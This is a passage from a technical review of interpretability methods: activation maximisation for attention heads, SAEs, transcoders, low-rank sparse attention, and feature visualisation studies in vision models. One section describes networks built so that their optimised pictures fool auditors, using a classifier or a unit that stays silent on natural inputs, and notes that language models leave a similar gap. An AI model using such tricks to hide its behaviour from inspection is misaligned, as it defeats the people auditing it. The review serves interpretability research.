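It is also unclear how to measure how similar two inputs are for a head. One induction prompt might repeat "lamp" and another "moss", with no tokens in common. The head writes a different vector for each, so measures based on tokens or outputs would count them as different behaviours. A better test may be to replace every copy of a token with another token and check whether the head still attends to the same position. An induction head should, but a head that recognises web addresses should not if the replaced token was "://". No published study appears to have tried diverse optimisation on a single head.

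Clustering can provide starting points instead. A researcher could group the head's top passages by their queries, keys or weighted values and begin one search from each group. HeadVis separates the line-width head's behaviours this way, but it doesn't separate the answer-selection head's examples. Clustering can't recover a behaviour that is missing from the top passages, and it becomes difficult if behaviours overlap. For example, head 1.4 sometimes combines induction with attention to recent tokens at the same position, and this combination could appear as a separate behaviour.

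### Learned units in place of heads

Another option is to replace heads with units that each have a single behaviour. Researchers have tried three main kinds. In all three, each unit writes in one fixed direction and has a single activation for a search to maximise.

Attention-output SAEs are the simplest to train. Kissane and colleagues inspected 30 random latents from each layer of GPT-2 small and judged 80% interpretable on average, ranging from 60% to 97% across layers. For a layer-6 autoencoder in Gemma-2B, the figure was 66%. In a million tokens, the two-layer model's "board" latent stayed inactive only 68 times when its pattern occurred. In many of these cases, the text gave stronger evidence for a different repeated token.

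An input that maximises one of these latents is a prompt on which the layer writes a particular thing, but it does not show why the heads attended where they did. Kissane and colleagues list this as a limitation. Jermyn and colleagues add that each head's contribution to a latent varies from prompt to prompt, and that the latent's activations are visible only at the query position. They also found that adding these latents to diagrams of a model's computation helped less than they had expected, because the latents were often easy to guess from the rest of the diagram.

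Friedman and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each head. This avoids the changing mixture of heads, but it splits any behaviour that several heads share across autoencoders. One latent, in head 0.10, tends to be more active when "games" appears several times in the text. Friedman and colleagues argue that such counting rules are hard to discover by reading passages. A token search might do better, since it can keep adding copies of "games" as long as the activation rises.

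Multi-token transcoders include the movement of information between positions. An encoder gives unit $m$ an activation $s_m(j)$ at each key position, and the unit combines the attention patterns of the layer's heads with learned coefficients $\lambda_{mk}$. Its activation at the query position is

$$F_m(i) = \sum_{j \le i} \Big( \sum_k \lambda_{mk}\, a^{(k)}_{ij} \Big)\, s_m(j),$$

where $a^{(k)}_{ij}$ is the attention weight in head $k$. Maximising $F_m(i)$ can therefore activate a behaviour that several heads share, and the result shows both what the unit reads and where it writes.

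Jermyn and colleagues trained these transcoders with 100,000 units on an 18-layer model. One unit attended to surprising items, such as a few 2s in a list of 1s. Some coefficients were negative, so a unit could add attention to the current token and subtract attention to the previous one. A search on such a unit can raise the activation by moving attention away from a token, which would make the prompt harder to interpret. The transcoder takes its attention patterns unchanged from the original model, so it doesn't explain how they arise.

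Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) replaces the whole attention layer with thousands of small heads, only a few of which are active at a time. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* reports that the small heads include cleaner and more specific versions of induction heads, successor heads and heads that attend to the first token. Unlike the other two methods, Lorsa learns its own attention patterns, so a researcher can search for a prompt that maximises a small head's output and inspect where that head attends. But the result describes the replacement layer, so the researcher still has to check that the original heads respond to the same prompt.

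Luger and colleagues point out that a copying head needs a different direction for each kind of content it copies, so methods in which each unit writes in only one direction split this single behaviour into many units. For example, each induction latent that Kissane and colleagues found predicts one particular token, so we would have to compare the maxima of many latents to recognise the general rule.

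There may be no natural size for a unit. Jermyn and colleagues grouped their transcoder units by the heads each unit uses, expecting small groups for narrow associations and large ones for copying. Instead, group sizes varied smoothly, with many small groups and progressively fewer large ones.

### The QK side remains complicated

None of the three methods simplifies the match between query and key. The SAEs and transcoders rely on the original heads' attention, and Lorsa's new QK circuits still have high rank and are shared by groups of units.

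A QK circuit of rank 1 would be much easier to describe. Its score is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\mu_1\, (x_i \cdot u_1)(x_j \cdot v_1)}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

so it depends on only one number from the query position and one from the key position. Even this circuit has two maxima. A query along $u_1$ matches a key along $v_1$, but a query along $-u_1$ also matches a key along $-v_1$, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

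At high rank, many token pairs may tie for the best match. Suppose a circuit takes the dot product of two token embeddings, and all embeddings have the same norm. Each token then matches itself better than it matches any other token, and every token matches itself equally well. With GPT-2's vocabulary, one behaviour would produce 50,257 equally good pairs. Finding several maxima is therefore not enough to show that a head is polysemantic.

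Luger and colleagues suspect that sums of rank-1 heads can't reproduce every real head. Many behaviours may need only two to six dimensions, which researchers have some experience of interpreting, but others may need nearly all of a head's dimensions. They suggest starting with a simple case like the line-width head and looking for three smaller heads that each perform one of its behaviours and together reproduce its output. A search could then find a separate maximising input for each smaller head.

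Jermyn and colleagues were working on a method called QK diagonalisation. It trains one set of features on a head's queries and another on its keys, and allows each query feature to interact with only one key feature. The method adds up the scores of all the pairs and applies a softmax, and it is trained to approximate the head's real attention pattern. Each pair could be a separate target for activation maximisation, with one search for text that activates the query feature and another for the key feature. Jermyn and colleagues were testing both rank-1 and higher-rank pairs, and a high-rank pair could again have many equally good matches.

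## How do the results for text compare with visualising image models?

Activation maximisation could be hard to apply to attention heads because text is discrete, or because a head relates pairs of positions. Vision transformers help separate these explanations because they have attention heads but take images as input, so a search can adjust pixels by gradient ascent. Studies of image models also show how much optimised inputs help people when the method works.

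### Attention heads with pixels as input

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Besides maximising one coordinate summed over all patches, Ghiasi and colleagues penalised differences between neighbouring pixels and evaluated each step on eight randomly altered copies of the picture. If $a_1, \dots, a_8$ are the alterations (shifts, changes of colour and added noise), the full objective is

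$$x^* = \arg\max_x \sum_{r=1}^{8} \Big( \sum_p A_{l,p,k}(a_r(x)) - \lambda\, \mathrm{TV}(a_r(x)) \Big),$$

where TV is the total difference between neighbouring pixels and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

This search gave readable pictures for neurons in the feed-forward layers after 400 steps. The picture for one neuron in layer 5 looks like gravel. The photograph that activated this neuron most shows a lizard on a gravel road, and the neuron responded to the gravel, not the lizard. The optimised picture therefore showed which part of the photograph activated the neuron, which is the advantage that Olah and colleagues claimed for optimisation. Early layers gave edges and textures and later layers gave whole objects, as in convolutional networks such as GoogLeNet, which apply the same small filters across an image.

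The same search gave only noisy, finely detailed patterns for keys, queries and values. Pixels are continuous, and the search worked elsewhere in the same network, so discrete tokens can't be the only reason attention is hard to visualise.

Ghiasi and colleagues attribute the poor pictures for keys, queries and values to their small number of coordinates. In the model they mainly used, keys, queries and values each have 768 coordinates across all heads, while the feed-forward layer has 3,072 neurons, which they suggest lets it represent concepts separately. In an appendix, they add that pictures for the inputs to attention layers were roughly meaningful in early layers, where they think there are fewer features to store, but not in deeper ones.

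Width can't be the whole explanation, because the GoogLeNet layers that give readable pictures have only 256 to 1,024 channels. The activation function also acts on each feed-forward neuron separately, which gives each neuron a role of its own that a single query or key coordinate lacks.

The choice of target may also have contributed to the failure. Suppose three patches have values of 0.5, 0 and 0 in one key coordinate, and a query has a value of 2 in the same coordinate. If we ignore the other coordinates and the scaling, the scores are 1, 0 and 0, and the attention weights are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. Raising the key coordinate by 3 in every patch increases the target, which is the sum over patches, from 0.5 to 9.5. But the scores become 7, 6 and 6, which give the same attention weights as before. The search can therefore greatly increase the target without changing where the head attends.

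The experiment therefore doesn't show whether whole heads can be visualised. A closer control would keep the pixels but maximise the log-odds of attention between two patches, or the output of one head.

### Optimised pictures and real photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether optimised pictures help people predict how GoogLeNet responds to photographs. For each channel, participants saw nine pictures that excite it strongly and nine that excite it least, then chose which of two new photographs excites it strongly. The reference pictures were either made with Olah and colleagues' method or taken from a dataset of photographs. The researchers had intended the dataset photographs as a simple baseline.

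Photographs helped participants more, and those who saw them were also more confident and answered about 3.7 seconds faster on the trials they got right. People with experience of neural networks did no better than others, and channels the researchers had picked as easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than random ones.

Photographs might have an unfair advantage in this test because the two images participants choose between are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that such explanations are meant to account for responses to natural images. Advocates of optimisation had also claimed that optimised images would show more precisely what a channel responds to because they are free to depart from natural images.

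Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this claim more directly. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a plain square covering a different part, and had to choose the copy that excites the channel more. Someone who knows that the channel responds to a dog's head and not the grass around it should choose the copy that leaves the head uncovered.

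| Task | No reference pictures | Optimised pictures | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs, 10 participants | near 50% | 82% | 92% |
| The same, second experiment | – | 72% | 91% |
| The same, with only one reference picture | – | about 65% | 73% |
| The same, repeated online with 130 people per group | – | 65% | 84% |
| Choose between two covered copies, 50 people per group | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

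On the task with covered copies, optimised pictures and photographs worked equally well, but neither helped much. A participant who always chose the copy with the main object less covered would score 63% without knowing anything about the channel. The two researchers who designed the task scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, so the low scores aren't due to careless answers. These results suggest that photographs are better for recognising what a channel responds to, and that neither kind of picture shows precisely which part of an image causes the response.

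*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the first task to nine models and more than 1,900 participants. Photographs again helped more than optimised pictures. Optimised pictures helped significantly more for a network trained to resist small adversarial changes than for the ordinary version, but still less than photographs.

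With photographs, participants scored about 80% on all the models, though slightly lower on the newest ones than on GoogLeNet. Accuracy fell sharply when the two photographs in the question excited the unit less extremely. What excites a unit most therefore seems a poor guide to its moderate responses.

The researchers did not use optimised pictures for vision transformers, because there was no generally accepted way to make them and one step of Ghiasi and colleagues' procedure "seems hard to justify". The researchers' experiment therefore doesn't show whether other people would find those pictures helpful.

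These results can't be compared directly with Cardoso and colleagues' ratings of optimised prompts, because predicting responses to new inputs is harder than recognising a known pattern.

### Pictures that don't match a network's behaviour

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose optimised pictures are unrelated to how the networks respond to photographs. In one altered version of GoogLeNet, a unit responds to feathers in photographs, but gradient ascent on the same unit could produce a picture of a doughnut.

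The alteration relies on a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from optimised pictures. The two are easy to tell apart because the search starts from noise, and the classifier was right for 99.49% of the inputs in a test set. If the input is a photograph, the unit copies the activation of an existing feather unit. Otherwise, it copies the activation of a doughnut unit. Geirhos and colleagues rearranged the pictures of the whole last layer in this way, and the network's accuracy at classifying photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

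Their second method needs no classifier and instead uses the fact that optimised pictures usually activate a unit far more than photographs do. Suppose a filter's response $z$ reaches at most 10 on photographs but 40 on optimised pictures. An extra unit that computes $\max(0, z - 10)$ outputs 0 on every photograph but reaches 30 on optimised pictures. By mixing an unrelated pattern into the filter, the researchers can make optimisation produce that pattern. When they did this to all 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50, another image classifier, the units gave almost identical pictures and the network's accuracy did not change.

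Both methods require access to the model, so they mainly concern auditors inspecting a network that someone else trained. But Geirhos and colleagues also found a problem in an ordinary GoogLeNet. They optimised pictures to activate units in the last layer, which each stand for a class such as "cat", and compared how these pictures and real photographs activated every earlier layer.

On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Optimised pictures scored around 0 through the first two thirds of the network, so a picture optimised for "cat" was no more like a photograph of a cat than a photograph of an aeroplane was. Scores rose only in the last third. Some difference is harmless in the earliest layers, which respond to edges and textures, but the difference extended into layers that respond to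 parts of objects.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what extreme inputs can reveal. Let a unit's activation $f(x)$ range from $f_{\min}$ to $f_{\max}$. Someone who always guesses the midpoint is never wrong by more than

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}.$$

Knowing the inputs that produce the highest and lowest activations does not allow any prediction method to guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For any network, there is another with the same two extremes that behaves differently in between. This result only concerns guarantees, so extreme inputs may still be informative about the networks that training usually produces. The participants' score of 82% with optimised pictures suggests that these inputs often are informative.

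The reasoning doesn't depend on pixels, so it should also apply to prompts. Prompts found by token search often activate SAE latents well above the corpus maximum, so language models also have a gap that a silent unit could use. The gap is even larger for the continuous vectors that Baeumel and colleagues optimised in BERT.

### Better pictures for modern networks

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always alongside other methods such as dataset examples. Other researchers have worked on improving the pictures.

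Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that older methods fail on modern networks because they allow too much fine detail. An image can be written as a sum of waves, from broad to very fine, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests lie). When Fel and colleagues applied Olah and colleagues' method to a vision transformer, the fine waves in the resulting images were much stronger than in photographs.

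Their own method, MACO, fixes every magnitude at its average over a set of photographs and optimises only the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\, f\Big(\tau\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big)\Big).$$

Here $r$ contains the fixed magnitudes and $\varphi$ the phases, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image. The average is over random alterations $\tau$, which crop the image and add noise. Fel and colleagues optimised the phases because people recognise objects mainly by phase. They produced pictures for the classes and intermediate channels of vision transformers. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats the claim that MACO was the first method to do this for large modern networks without a learned model of images.

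Excess fine detail could also have contributed to the noisy pictures of keys and queries. But Ghiasi and colleagues got readable pictures of feed-forward neurons with the same procedure, so fine detail can't be the only cause. Running MACO on keys and queries would show how much it contributes.

In September 2023, 191 people took an online version of the test with covered photographs. The odds of a correct answer were about 2.5 times as high with MACO's pictures as with none, and 1.9 times as high as with pictures from Olah and colleagues' method. This is good evidence that MACO improves on that method. But no group saw photographs as references, and each unit stood for a whole class, such as llamas or broccoli, so the test doesn't show whether MACO's pictures are as useful as photographs for the intermediate channels that Borowski and colleagues studied.

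Text has no obvious equivalent of fixing the magnitudes. The nearest approach is to draw replacement tokens from a language model's predictions, as ADAPT does. This keeps the search closer to natural text but, unlike MACO, it relies on a learned model.

### Vision transformers since 2025

Some recent work on vision transformers uses dataset examples instead of optimised images. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream in every layer of three vision transformers, and labelled about 6,600 latents by looking at the photographs, patches and classes that activate each one most.

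Both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found the latents easier to interpret than raw neurons in every layer. This fits Ghiasi and colleagues' view that these models pack many concepts into few coordinates. The ratings did not cover queries or keys. Showing the most active patch made a clear difference. For example, one early latent responds to an L-shaped corner only if the corner lies within a single patch, which someone who saw only whole photographs could easily miss.

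The researchers left attention out of their account because it would make the explanation too large to read. A typical vision transformer divides an image into 196 patches and adds one token for the whole image. Any position can attend to any other, so each head has $197^2 = 38{,}809$ attention weights per image, far more than for a typical sentence.

Instead, they averaged each latent over all patches and traced how latents in one layer affect those in the next. They then kept only the most important latents and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct class remained. Averaged over different numbers of latents, 94% remained for the standard vision transformer, compared with 61% for raw neurons. This kind of explanation can show that one latent contributes to another, but not which head moved the information or which patch it came from.

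In *Vision Transformer Visualization*, Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2022) followed attention between patches. They displayed the information in a neuron by weighting each patch of a given image by the attention it receives. But they averaged the attention weights over all heads in a layer, which can hide what each head does. If one head gives two patches weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.5 for both.

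### Text and images compared

| | Image models | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Activation compared with dataset examples | Usually far higher | Higher for most SAE latents, unknown for single heads |
| Readability | Good for many channels and feed-forward neurons, poor for keys, queries and values | Often ungrammatical, but usually interpretable for strongly activated SAE latents |
| Reliability across runs | Most starting images led to similar patterns in early experiments on small networks | Large differences between runs for some neurons and latents |
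| Cost | At most 90 seconds per picture for Ghiasi and colleagues | About 80 to 200 seconds per run |
| What the result shows | A visual pattern | A pattern of tokens, which may include repeated tokens |

The run times come from different models and hardware, so they show only that the two searches take a similar amount of time per run. The difference in reliability probably matters more in practice, because a token search may need many more runs for each target.

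The result for a head also has to show how two positions are related. This is easier to see in text, because its parts are separate and easy to name. In the prompt "lamp seven moss quick seven", the repeated word is obvious, and replacing either copy of "seven" tests whether the head's attention depends on the match. In a picture, the same relation might appear as two patches with similar textures, and a viewer would have little reason to compare those two out of 196 patches. In both cases, the researcher still has to run the model on the optimised input and read the attention weights to find out which positions the head connects.
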